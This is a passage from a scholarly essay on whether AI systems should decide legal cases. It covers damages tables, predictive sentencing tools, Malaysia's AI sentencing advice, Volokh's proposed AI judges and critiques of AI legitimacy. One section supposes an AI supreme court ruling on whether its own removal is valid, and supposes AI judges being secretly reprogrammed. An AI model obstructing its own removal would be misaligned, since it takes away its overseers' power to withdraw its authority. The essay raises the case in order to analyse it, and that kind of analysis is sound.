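A doctor assesses the loss of the fingers at 10 per cent, so the victim gets €28,000. If the doctor should have assessed it at 15 per cent, the award is €23,000 too low, and the victim can prove it on appeal. Before the table existed, nobody could have shown that €28,000 was wrong. The ministry could test an AI system on this task by counting how often it picks the wrong cell in the table.

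Now suppose the victim is an amateur cellist who has played in the same quartet every week for twenty-five years. She can't claim lost earnings, because nobody paid her to play, and the table has no column for music. The judge must first decide whether losing a hobby is "exceptional", which is a mixed question. The judge may then leave the award at €28,000 or raise it to as much as €35,000, which is again a constitutive question, but with a smaller *S*. An award of €40,000, lawful a year earlier, is no longer allowed. The ministry could add a column for musicians, but the table would still miss other victims, such as a father who uses sign language with his deaf daughter.

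### Forecasting a fair rent

In 2020 many Italian shops and gyms closed under lockdown and could not pay their rent. Courts had no table to guide them, and some reduced the rent on grounds of fairness while others refused. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, describe a prototype called A.I.A.Co. that suggested a figure.

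The researchers had too few usable real cases, so they generated 600 imaginary ones from 25 facts that judges usually consider. In one, the tenant of a sports centre in Bari paid €5,600 a month, lost 85 per cent of his income for nine months and received a tax credit for 60 per cent of the rent. Thirty judges read the cases and either refused a rent reduction or chose one between 5 and 100 per cent. The researchers received 557 answers and trained several models to predict them.

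The best model missed the judge's figure by 10.85 percentage points on average, or about €600 a month on the Bari rent. A much simpler linear model did about as well. Three facts (the tenant's loss of income, the amount of public support and the rent itself) accounted for more than 71 per cent of the prediction.

An error of 11 points is hard to evaluate without knowing how much judges would disagree about the same case. The data can't show this because, with 557 answers to 600 cases, it seems that no two judges assessed the same one. If one judge would have cut the Bari rent by 20 per cent and another by 50, even the best possible forecast would miss their answers by 15 points on average. Some of the model's error may therefore come from disagreement among judges, which no model could remove.

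Parton and colleagues compare their system, A.I.A.Co., with the Milan tables, because a judge may depart from either and give reasons. The comparison fairly describes how judges would use the system, but the two differ in authority. A court body drew up the tables for other judges to use, and the highest court endorsed them. A.I.A.Co. only estimated what 30 judges would do. If the legislature had published the model's suggestions as a table, they would have had the authority they lacked as predictions.

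A referee also asked whether automated prediction suits events that are exceptional by nature. The researchers replied that they only wanted to offer a fair basis for renegotiation, and left the contradiction for later work. In December 2022, further funding for the prototype was still undecided.

### When the average becomes the rule

Courts may start to follow a forecast without anyone adopting it as a rule. In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), Vincent Chiao argues for an algorithm that predicts what a typical local judge would consider a proportionate sentence. The prediction would not bind the judge, who could set it aside in an unusual case. Each new sentence would go into the data, so the algorithm would keep up with judicial opinion.

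The ten awards for the lost fingers show what could happen. A model trained on them predicts the average, €28,000. Suppose each judge gives this prediction a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to the figure *a* that he or she would otherwise have chosen. The new award is

*a*′ = *w* × 28,000 + (1 − *w*) × *a*

If *w* is one half, the most generous judge's award falls from €40,000 to €34,000 and the least generous judge's rises from €18,000 to €23,000. The average stays at €28,000, but the gap between them halves. If the judges come to see their new awards as normal and the process repeats each year, the highest and lowest awards are less than €700 apart after five rounds. Victims then receive about what the ministry's table would have given them, although no ministry chose the figure and nobody has had to defend it.

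The average also becomes harder to change. Suppose the judges later decide that courts have undervalued this injury by €8,000. If they give the prediction three-quarters of the weight, their awards rise by only €2,000 in the first year. Retraining the model every year on the latest awards would help, as Chiao expects, but after five years the awards would still be about €1,900 below what the judges think is right. Crootof (2019) names this sort of danger in the title of her paper, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

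Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that bringing judges closer to their average is an improvement. Suppose three similar offenders receive 10, 14 and 18 months when the just sentence is 8, a total of 18 months too many. If an algorithm's advice changes the sentences to 13, 14 and 15 months, the total excess is still 18 months, because the first offender serves three months more and the third serves three months fewer. The example is plausible because many philosophers who think that offenders should get what they deserve also think that courts punish most crimes too severely.

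Ryberg raises the possibility that each further month of undeserved prison is worse than the one before. If the harm grew with the square of the excess, the harm in this example would fall from 140 to 110, and making sentences converge would be worthwhile even if their average were wrong. Sentencing data can't show whether harm grows this way, because that is a moral question.

Ryberg's objection depends on there being a just sentence that the average could differ from. If 10, 14 and 18 months are all acceptable, the average of 14 months isn't mistaken, and treating the three offenders more alike seems clearly better. But then the past sentences also give no reason to prefer 14 months to 12, which strengthens the case for having an authority choose the figure.

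A newer experiment has the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treats closeness to the average as a sign of closeness to any plausible correct sentence.

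That inference fails if the average is far enough from the right answer. Suppose three judges choose 4, 6 and 8 years and a model chooses 6.2, very close to their average of 6. If the right sentence is 4 years, the judges miss it by 2 years on average and the model misses it by 2.2. The experiment is good evidence that models are consistent. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study with real cases, also found them consistent, and found a strong correlation between their sentences and the courts'. But that correlation would still be strong if every sentence were twice as long as it should be.

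### Codified and equitable justice

Re and Solow-Niederman's *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) explains why courts might drift from equitable justice, which relies on moral judgment about the person in court, towards codified justice, which relies on standard rules. Every legal system mixes the two, and codified justice is older than AI. A review on the website Jotwell mentions two of the article's American examples, the federal sentencing guidelines and the charts officials use for disability benefits.

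Codified justice costs less than discretionary justice, and AI lowers the cost further. Codified justice also looks impartial. The companies that sell the systems have a reason to emphasize the biases of human judges, many of which are real. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the greatest effect in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people have usually valued discretion most.

Re and Solow-Niederman also expect pressure to rewrite the law so that machines can apply it. Some American definitions of murder require a "malignant heart". If an AI system could decide most murder cases from measurable facts, they suggest, that moral requirement would begin to look like a costly distraction, and lawmakers might remove it. Because a legislature has the authority to do so, the thesis about delegation gives no grounds for objecting, even though the law would have changed to make it easier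 for machines to apply and not because anyone had rethought what makes a killing murder.

They also worry that the law will stop adapting. Judges' views can change as they age and read the news, and new judges replace those who retire. The US Supreme Court seemed to change its views after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. An AI system might need a deliberate update to change in this way, and governments and programmers would have to agree on what the update contained.

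A current language model can read a letter of apology, or a transcript of what the offender said to the victim, and comment on how sincere it seems. So one part of Re and Solow-Niederman's 2019 argument is out of date, namely that AI would tend to neglect sincerity and remorse because data seldom capture them. But how many months an apology should take off a sentence is still a constitutive question.

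Re and Solow-Niederman consider four responses: cautious experiments, "coding equity" into the system, dividing the work between humans and machines, and a larger role for government in the market for AI justice. Coding equity might mean instructing a system to reduce the sentence of anyone who stole out of need, but somebody must still define need and set the reduction. Dividing the work resembles the thesis examined here, and they warn that it has its own difficulties. They consider a larger role for government the most promising single response.

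### Sentencing advice in Malaysia

Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, have used AI sentencing advice since February 2020. A company owned by the Sarawak government built the system from cases decided between 2014 and 2019. At first it covered drug possession in Sabah and rape in Sarawak. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) explains that the judge enters facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, as well as the quantity of drugs in drug cases. The system then recommends a sentence based on similar past cases.

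Nobody seems to have chosen those facts by asking what ought to affect a sentence. Members of the courts' AI committee, interviewed for Mohd Nizam's *Seeing Eye to AI* (2021), said that for the drug offence they had identified the factors lawyers plead most often. The developers did deliberately exclude one factor, race, according to Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022).

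Chandran also cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases. Some of the other judges reduced the sentence because of mitigating circumstances, and some increased it as a stronger deterrent. The advice evidently neither dictated sentences in those early cases nor made them uniform, and no published study appears to have measured whether sentences for similar crimes became more alike.

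The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes three reported cases:

| Case | AI recommendation | Trial court | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 g of methamphetamine (2020) | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
| Causing hurt (2021) | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| 0.07 g of methamphetamine (2025) | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

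Three cases can't show a trend, but it is puzzling that the recommendation was ten months in both drug cases when one offender had seven times as much of the drug as the other. Perhaps such small quantities hardly affect sentences, or other facts offset the difference. In the 2025 appeal, the offender argued that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant, but it did not decide whether ten months was a sound recommendation.

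In mid-2021, courts in Kuala Lumpur began to use the system for 20 types of crime. Its recommendations were still based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, so the habits of judges there could influence sentences in the capital, even though no legislature or higher court had decided that they should. The Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines. A defence lawyer, Hamid Ismail, told Chandran that the AI "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its advice without question.

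A prediction can also affect a case before any judge sees it. The Sarawak Tribune reported that court officials planned to tell accused people the likely outcome in advance so that they could decide whether to plead guilty. If someone pleads guilty because the system predicts ten months, the prediction has influenced the result. According to Liew in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the courts also planned to extend the system to compensation for injuries such as a broken leg. This would have given them an equivalent of the Milan tables, built from past awards but with sums that no body had agreed on.

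Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, said in December 2025 that judges in Sabah and Sarawak were not bound by the advice. He also said that the judiciary was exploring its use in Peninsular Malaysia, which suggests that the 2021 expansion had not become routine there. He contrasted a thief facing an eleventh charge with someone who steals to feed a hungry baby, and said that only human judges could weigh such factors (Malay Mail, 2025). The hungry baby is the better example because the database has no field for it, whereas the serial thief is a poor one because a table can easily take account of ten earlier convictions.

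### Consistency and the individual case

The argument for consistency is strongest when sentences vary for reasons unrelated to the crime. Ryberg cites a four-year study from Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. A sentencing table would have prevented most of that difference, and a prediction might have too if both judges had taken it seriously.

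But consistency depends on a prior decision about which cases are alike, and someone with authority has to make that decision. The invented damages table treats the cellist the same as a forty-year-old who never plays music. The Malaysian system can take into account whether a thief is married, but not whether the thief acted out of desperation or greed.

A table therefore helps most where judges' decisions vary widely and unusual cases are rare, as with minor injuries or traffic fines. It helps less in custody cases, where nearly every family has some important fact that no table lists. Even where a table works well, a judge needs some power to depart from it. English judges must follow sentencing guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. An AI system could help by searching the file for facts that the guideline leaves out. *Beyond black boxes and biases*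 (2025) proposes a separate AI system for each sentencing factor, using Indonesia's guidelines for corruption offences as an example. A judge could then check one assessment at a time and would still choose the sentence.

If judges have to explain a decision only when they depart from the AI's suggestion, following it is less work, and a busy magistrate will be tempted to follow it even when the case is unusual. Parton and colleagues would require the judge to justify the result in the particular case even when it matches the suggestion.

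## The functionalist objection: an AI could hold the authority too

When two candidates tie for first place in a British election, the returning officer, who runs the count, must choose between them by lot, sometimes by tossing a coin. The law then treats the winner as having received one extra vote. If the count is right, no further information could show which candidate should have the seat, so the question is constitutive, and the lot settles it. A functionalist can argue that constitutive questions are always settled this way, by a rule that gives legal effect to an event such as a judge's signature or a coin toss. If Parliament can give legal effect to a coin toss, it could do the same for the output of an AI system, which, unlike a coin, can take the evidence into account.

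One reply is that the returning officer holds the authority and the coin is only a method. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly argues that a driver's duty to stop at a red light comes from the law, not from the light. The functionalist can accept this and extend it to judges. On Kelsen's account, a judge's order binds people only because a higher norm requires them to obey it. Parliament could therefore require people to obey the orders of a particular AI system. A joiner could then go to prison for defying the system, even if it were described as a mere instrument of the statute.

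The tied election shows that something other than a human decision can settle a constitutive question, but it doesn't show that this would be a good way to settle a lawsuit. Tied candidates have equal claims, and chance treats them equally. In the joiner's case, there are reasons for and against stopping the machines at nine rather than ten, and an appeal court could overturn a judge who tossed a coin instead of weighing them.

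### Ability, authority and merit

Suppose an AI system reads the file on the workshop and writes an order to keep the machines off between ten at night and seven in the morning, with twelve pages of reasons. Someone who favours AI judges might be making any of three claims about it:

- the system can produce the ruling;
- a legislature can give the system authority, so that the ruling binds the joiner;
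- a legislature should do so.

The first claim is about ability, and one can test it by comparing the system's rulings with those of judges. The second is about law. The order would bind nobody now, but a legislature with the necessary powers could change that. The third is about what makes a good court, and neither a test score nor a statute can establish it.

The thesis that constitutive questions need a human with authority could mean either the second claim, that existing law reserves these questions for humans, or the third, that the law ought to. If it meant that only a human decision could settle them, it would be false, because a coin toss could too.

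### A contest for opinion writers

The best-known argument for AI judges is based on ability. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a contest named after John Henry, the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. The machine competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the machine's. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human. An AI candidate for a supreme court would compete against experienced appeal judges, the people it would replace.

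When the task is applying the law, the experts, perhaps retired judges, would decide which opinions persuade them. Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because observers disagree about what is correct, and a single observer may find several answers defensible. The evaluator has to agree with the result, including any discretionary choice, and not just admire the opinion's craftsmanship. The test for fact-finding would use recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, for example because conclusive evidence turned up later. The two tests roughly match the distinction between constitutive and epistemic questions, although Volokh would let AI decide both kinds.

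An AI that can write persuasive briefs would need only one more ability to act as a judge, the ability to choose between results. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each available result, then choose the result whose opinion evaluators would find most persuasive. If its best opinions for stopping at nine, ten and eleven would persuade 55, 70 and 60 per cent of evaluators, it would order the joiner to stop at ten.

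Volokh compares letting an AI decide cases to promoting a lawyer in a law firm. A partner checks each of a junior lawyer's drafts until the firm decides that the junior's work is generally good enough. The firm then makes the junior a partner and stops checking. If judges almost never needed to revise an AI's draft opinions, a legal system could likewise let the AI decide. Volokh thinks the main advantage of an AI judge over a human judge with an AI assistant is that removing the human would also remove human prejudices.

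Volokh answers most objections by arguing that an AI judge should be evaluated by its output. One objection is that a machine cannot truly follow rules. Volokh imagines "Judge Robby", a program that generates millions of opinions and filters them against precedent. He argues that if experts find its opinions more faithful to the rules than a human's, its inner workings don't matter. He gives a similar answer to the objection that a machine may be incapable of compassion. A court needs compassionate judgments, and evaluators can assess opinions for compassion too.

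Winning the contest is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't make the winner a judge. Volokh agrees that AI judges would need constitutional authorisation in the United States, because the Constitution seems to be written for human judges who take oaths and draw salaries. Volokh gets from ability to merit by adding the functionalist premise that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to fair, sound and efficient results.

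Even with that premise, persuasiveness is a doubtful way to judge answers to constitutive questions. A good enough writer could write a convincing opinion for nine o'clock and another for eleven. Suttle and Lillis found that when AI models judge a hard case, the advocate's skill can change the outcome. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of practice, but they got that practice against human lawyers.

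The highest score also depends on who the evaluators are. A panel of light sleepers might prefer nine. Volokh accepts this, and expects there to be rival AI judges with different legal philosophies and a political process for choosing among them, perhaps with elected evaluators. People would then make the choice when they picked the panel rather than in the courtroom, much as Coan and Surden's "conservation of judgment" would predict.

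### A judge that answers in advance

Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, assumes that the technology works and asks who could still object. He imagines a democratic republic founded in 2030, where human legislators write the statutes and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. A citizen can describe a planned action to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal. If the citizen goes ahead and is prosecuted, the ruling will match that answer. The country has no case law and no lawyers.

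Kieffaber's argument addresses textualists, who think courts should apply the words of a statute and not the purposes or moral views behind it. Textualists defend their method as predictable, legitimate and democratic, but Kieffaber argues that only predictability is fundamental. He says democracy cannot aim at morality or freedom, since a large enough majority can vote for a wicked law or vote freedom away, which leaves predictability as its highest ideal. Human judges make law unpredictable through bias, error and disagreement about words that have no settled meaning. A single machine that always ruled consistently would avoid this, so a consistent textualist should welcome it. Anyone who objects must be relying on moral beliefs that textualism excludes.

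The same dilemma can serve as an argument against textualism. *AI and the Law*, a collection by the newsletter The New Digest, which had published an earlier version of the argument, presents Judge.AI as a reductio ad absurdum of textualism. By this argument, textualism leads to Judge.AI, so readers who find Judge.AI unacceptable should give up textualism.

Kieffaber's discussion of indeterminacy is the part of his argument most relevant to authority. He accepts that some legal questions have no answer in the text, and says that for those Judge.AI "could flip a coin". The machine would only need to pick an answer, disclose it before the citizen acts and keep to it afterwards. This deals with Dworkin's complaint about judges who create duties after the event. If the joiner can ask in January whether half past ten is too late, and the machine replies that it is, he has the duty before he acts,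 even if the machine chose that answer by flipping a coin.

But the arrangement works less well for a dispute between neighbours than for a citizen worried about taxes. The joiner's query gives him notice, but the woman next door gets no chance to argue. Judge.AI's answer also depends on the description it receives. A joiner who asks about ten late nights and then works forty can still end up in court over how many there were, so Kieffaber is wrong that only an idiot would need a trial.

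Predictability also can't determine who should choose the hour, since nine, ten and eleven would all be predictable once announced. Kieffaber lets citizens who dislike an answer petition the legislature to reword the statute or "patch" the algorithm, so elected humans keep final authority over the law. His example makes the second claim easy to believe, because he can stipulate without contradiction that Judge.AI has the force of law. The third claim depends on treating predictability as the only aim. He expects readers to place themselves somewhere between formalism and moralism, and he denies that they can. But a judge can value predictability enough to follow an inconvenient text and still think other things matter where the text doesn't settle the case.

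### Whether the reasons must be the judge's own

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, of Yale Law School, argues that an AI's judgments would be defective even if they matched a good human judge's word for word, because the AI would not have reached them for legal or moral reasons. This hypothetical grants the functionalist even more than Volokh asks for.

The argument uses two imaginary judges. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and calculates what ink a human judge would have put on the page. A "syntax monster" does the same from patterns in existing texts. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully answer only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster only that certain words tend to follow others. Neither answer attempts to justify the payment, so Tom could reasonably laugh and leave. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says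 AI systems are in the same position, because they work by correlation. People expect a judge to decide for reasons that could count as a justification, but they don't expect this of an economist, whose forecasts rest on correlations anyway.

The standard is deliberately low. A judge can meet it with bad reasons, or by applying a rule mechanically, because the rule is then the reason. One could then ask whether an AI's rulings depend on the rules. In Posner and Saran's first experiment, GPT-4o responded to precedent and the human judges did not, so by that measure the model was better at deciding on legal grounds.

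Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably answer that precedent influenced the model only as one more correlation. But nothing in a single brain cell concerns the law either. He replies that conscious human reasoning cannot be reduced to the brain processes beneath it, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to its circuits. Functionalists deny that difference, and he supports the claim about human reasoning mostly by appealing to a consensus among philosophers. He also allows that machines might be conscious and might fully understand their own judgments. If a system understood the planning condition and changed its order whenever the condition changed, it is hard to see what the system would lack.

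The article covers only AI that predicts what humans would do. This description is incomplete for current language models, which developers also train by rewarding correct solutions to problems. A reward is not a reason, so this training doesn't by itself refute the argument, but it makes the comparison with the syntax monster less close.

A more practical worry remains, because an AI's opinion may not explain why the AI reached its result. Volokh carefully avoids promising that it will, and requires only that the opinion support the result well. Suppose the system chose ten o'clock because of some irrelevant phrase in the joiner's defence, then wrote twelve persuasive pages about sleep. An appeal court could examine every page without finding the cause, which might affect the next case too. Volokh points out that human judges also rationalise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that showing human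 judges to be defective too is no argument for replacing them with machines.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's best argument concerns cases that have no right answer before they are decided. If good reasons support both ten and eleven, a persuasive opinion for ten is not enough to show the joiner why he lost the extra hour, since an equally persuasive opinion could have supported eleven. Ten is then the right answer partly because it came from a process people can defend. Courts can defend their process by saying that it decides cases on reasons, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a process based on correlations cannot be defended in that way. Checking each AI ruling afresh would restore the defence but make the AI redundant.

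Juries are a problem for this argument because they decide serious cases without giving reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this the one objection that may remain worrying. He suggests that jurors only find facts, or that each juror at least has reasons for voting, but admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury. If jurors only find facts, his argument would allow AI to do their work, which is close to this report's division between questions of information and questions of authority.

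A legislature could still give an AI authority. Ebrahimi Afrouzi describes a proper rationale as something most legal systems happen to require, and accepts that a system without this requirement is conceivable. He objects that such a system would be bad, which is a reply to the third claim.

### A new practice or the old one

William Lucy, a legal theorist at Durham University, argues that the enthusiasts have misdescribed a judge's job. He calls their position "technological evangelism" and divides it into three claims, about certainty, determinacy and partiality. He thinks these claims are incompatible with what he calls the standard view of adjudication, which is the usual account of how appeal judges in common law countries decide hard cases and why it is valuable that they do. He thinks the claims are also incompatible with the main rival accounts.

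On this argument, the standard view is the default because it describes an existing practice, so an evangelist who rejects the view also rejects the practice. Lucy concludes that algorithmic judging would be "not a game-changing intervention, but a game-ending one".

Lucy also quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the ideal legal system, if attainable, would be a code flexible and detailed enough to provide the right rule in advance for every conceivable situation. Judge.AI would supply something like that code on request. In an ordinary court, the parties to a hard case argue about what the rule should be, and a judge chooses one and explains the choice. A lookup service would be doing something different, even if it reached an answer faster.

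Lucy's argument works against anyone who thinks hard cases have certain answers that a computer could retrieve. It has less force against Volokh, who designed the persuasion test because there may be no demonstrably right answer. Kieffaber would admit the charge, since his own conclusion is the end of the legal profession. A functionalist can agree that the old practice would end and say that the new one would be cheaper, quicker and fairer to people who cannot afford lawyers. Against that reply, Lucy's argument shows only that functionalists cannot rely on the respect people have for courts and must show that the replacement deserves respect of its own. The argument also applies only to hard cases on appeal, and most cases are neither hard nor appealed.

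### What people accept as law

That respect is the subject of Avery's hard problem, which is whether machine-made law would be legitimate even if the machine reasoned perfectly. In a footnote, Avery considers the obvious legal answer, that a ruling may have authority because it comes from a properly authorised source, so an authorised AI would make good law. Avery replies that this shows only that the ruling is legally valid, while the hard problem is whether the people it governs would regard it as legitimate. In the terms used here, Avery concedes the second claim and leaves the third open.

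Avery illustrates the problem with two identical apples. People recognise the first as food but have no sense that the second is edible or worth keeping. An observer might conclude that the second is not really an apple, because producing those responses is part of being one. Law similarly has what the philosopher Donald Regan called a "halo", a felt claim to respect, and a text that lacked it might not be law in the full sense. The comparison is weak as it stands, since an unrecognised apple would still feed anyone who ate it, whereas a legal system depends on recognition. If officials stopped enforcing a court's orders and most people stopped obeying them, the court would have only formal authority.

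Surveys can therefore provide some evidence. Avery's *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025) describes experiments in which people read a court ruling about the use of a public park. In one version the court did all the work, in another it used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court only approved it. The ruling had the same wording in every version. Participants judged its moral authority, its power to influence moral beliefs and how well it reflected social norms. They rated the AI-written ruling significantly lower on all three. The ruling with AI research was also rated lower, but by a smaller margin. In a parallel experiment with statutes, participants also rated human work highest and automated work lowest.

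The wording never changed, so bad drafting cannot explain the difference. Avery's later essay gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and a statistically significant drop could be too small to affect whether anyone obeys a ruling. Avery also acknowledges that the samples were modest, that few such studies exist and that they cover a narrow range of jurisdictions. Participants may have suspected the AI of making mistakes, which is one of Avery's "easy" problems, or thought the judge lazy for approving someone else's work. A human court issued the ruling in every version, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to an AI that a legislature had openly appointed.

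Even a large effect would not prove that AI rulings lack legitimacy, because low ratings may reflect prejudice or unfamiliarity. If people gave less weight to identical judgments when they believed a woman had written them, that would not show that women make worse judges. Volokh nevertheless accepts that public rejection might be reason enough not to use AI judges, even if that rejection is irrational, because courts need acceptance to function. He expects attitudes to change, citing in vitro fertilisation as an example. In a 1969 American poll, 26 per cent approved of it and 62 per cent disapproved. By 1978, the year of the first such birth, 60 per cent approved and 28 per cent disapproved.

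Avery concedes that courts already using AI have seen no measurable fall in public trust attributable to it, but adds that most of these uses are recent and hard for the public to see.

The survey results are a problem for the thesis about delegation as well as for functionalists. Participants did not seem to draw their line between questions of information and questions of authority. In the second version, the judge kept all the authority, and research is mostly information work, yet the ruling still lost some standing. If public acceptance is a reason to keep AI from making binding choices, it is also a reason, perhaps a weaker one, to keep it from doing the research.

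### Taking the authority back

Another reply is that an AI could hold authority, but only if people ultimately conferred it. However well a system performs, it becomes a judge only when some person or body decides that it will be one, for which cases and for how long. These decisions create its authority. An AI could make them only if somebody had already given it that power, so the authority can eventually be traced back to people. On this view, those people or their successors must remain able to withdraw it.

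This reply allows a good deal of AI judging. Parliament could authorise a system to set stopping hours in noise disputes, and repeal the statute if the results were bad. No human would choose the hour when the joiner must stop work, but humans would have chosen the system and could replace it. The reply preserves human control over the system as a whole but gives up the requirement that a human answer each constitutive question.

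Volokh's design already includes much of this control. He sees little reason to give AI judges life tenure and suggests holding a new contest to replace them about every three years, as people replace computers. For the most divisive questions, such as abortion, he would allow an all-human council to review the AI supreme court's decisions. The AI chief justice would then take over about 90 per cent of the human chief justice's job.

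Frequent replacement creates a problem for judicial independence. Many legal systems make judges hard to remove so that governments cannot punish them for unwelcome rulings. An AI judge may not care about keeping its job, but whoever picks its successor can still get different rulings by picking a different program. A government that lost several cases could wait for the next contest. Volokh proposes replacing the machines often but giving the human evaluators long, staggered terms, perhaps of eighteen years. Judicial independence would then depend on the panel of evaluators, who would need the protections that judges have now.

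The legal power to revoke could also fail. Suppose a legislature votes to remove an AI supreme court, and someone challenges the vote as unconstitutional. If the AI court has final authority to interpret the constitution, it will decide whether its own removal is valid. Human supreme courts can face similar conflicts of interest, but a legislature designing an AI court could avoid this one by reserving such challenges for humans. Even a successful revocation would not undo the damages already paid and sentences already served under the court's final orders, and a legislature would have to decide whether to reopen those orders.

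Practical obstacles may matter more. A country that had closed its law schools and sent every case to one system could not return to human judges in a month. Having a single judge makes Kieffaber's republic predictable, but it also means that a hidden fault or a successful hacker could affect every case at once. Volokh also worries that AI judges could be secretly reprogrammed, though he notes that criminals can bribe or threaten human judges.

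People also need to know enough to tell when to use the power of revocation. Volokh raises the possibility that AI will one day outcompete human lawyers and judges so thoroughly that no retired ones remain to serve as evaluators. He expects that some scholars and activists would still know the law well enough. But they would have learned it without ever deciding a case, and might have to rely on AI systems to explain what the AI judges were doing. To keep its power of revocation usable, a legislature would probably have to keep sending some cases to human judges, even after AI judges had become better at deciding them.

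## The human-centred objection: the information work should not be split off

Suppose an AI system reads the diary, invoices and phone recordings from the workshop case and finds that the planer ran late on forty nights. The judge adopts this finding and keeps the authority to choose the remedy. Even if the finding is accurate, she has never heard the neighbour describe six months of broken sleep, or watched the joiner explain what the large order meant to his business. Human-centred critics think that this leaves her badly placed to choose the hour when the planer must stop, or that it wrongs the parties even if she chooses well.

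Some of these critics accept splitting off the information work. Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI can usefully manage information and summarise material in complex cases, and objects only to letting it do the judging (Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). Others would keep much more of the work for humans because they want a human involved for different reasons.

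### Seeing the people in the case

A judge may learn how much a dispute matters by finding out what happened. Suppose the neighbour, answering a question about dates, mentions that on the worst nights she drove to a car park and slept there. Her remark doesn't change the number of late nights, but it may change the judge's view of what an extra hour of quiet is worth. A system that the court had told to count the nights might not report the remark.

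The philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, offers a theory of this kind of learning. She uses "moral perception" to mean seeing one another as beings whose thoughts and feelings matter. It is often effortless, as when a parent notices a child shivering and wraps the child up, but it also often fails. Many people have misread the gestures of autistic people as meaningless, for example, and a parent may need years to learn to read an autistic child well. The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar applies the idea to judges, who must notice what is important in a case before they can respond to it. She thinks looking a citizen in the eye can lead a judge to put the law's general categories aside for a moment.

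Van Grunsven rejects the view, which she associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that perception is a separate module supplying neutral information for the rest of the mind to evaluate. She prefers enactivism, the theory that living things perceive their surroundings in terms of their own needs from the start. A hungry person, for example, sees an apple as something to eat. The thesis about delegation resembles Fodor's view because it treats a court as having one part that supplies facts and another that evaluates them.

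Enactivism is a theory of how people come to know things, so even if it is right, the number of late nights is still a question of information. But it gives a reason to doubt that a judge can delegate that question and still answer the others well.

Seeing people can also mislead a judge, as van Grunsven admits. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, but according to research she cites, employers won 92 per cent of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. Van Grunsven takes this as a sign that judges failed to see disabled people properly, though the figure doesn't show how many of the rulings were wrong. Sympathy also swayed the judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment.

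Van Grunsven would keep nearly all of the work human. She objects even to AI that only assists, because judges may defer to it and law schools may stop teaching the skills it replaces. Her one tentative exception is a "debiasing sparring partner", a system that reviews a judge's decisions and flags likely failures of perception. The judge would look at the case before seeing the system's feedback.

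Courts already accept aids that put some distance between judges and the parties. A DNA report contains nothing about anyone's life, but the judge can read it and still meet the defendant. Law clerks are a harder case for van Grunsven, because a judge who relies on a clerk's memo sees the parties through someone else's summary. Appeal judges seldom hear witnesses. If an AI summary is a bad substitute for a hearing, so is a clerk's. The argument therefore supports a rule that the judge must hear the parties before ruling better than it supports a ban on using a machine to count the nights.

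### A juror's doubt

In the film *Mercy* (2026), an AI judge gives a man accused of murder ninety minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, uses the film to argue that a score leaves out what jurors do with doubt. An AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors also have to consider what sort of uncertainty it is. Their doubt may mean that they need more discussion, or that the evidence isn't good enough.

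Suppose two juries both think guilt is 95 per cent probable. The first is unsure because nobody has checked the time on a receipt, and the second because the main witness seemed to be protecting someone. Despite the same estimate, the first jury should ask about the receipt, while the second may have to acquit.

Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared judging and punishing others because they thought those tasks belonged to God. Whitman suggests that the unanimity rule gave jurors "moral comfort", since twelve people shared the responsibility. On this account, part of a juror's doubt is reluctance to punish, which more evidence may not remove.

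A trial court partly sets the standard of proof it applies. Judges tell jurors little about what "beyond reasonable doubt" means, so each jury has to work out part of the standard for itself. A court that delegated the verdict to AI would therefore be delegating a choice about how much doubt is too much, as well as the assessment of the evidence.

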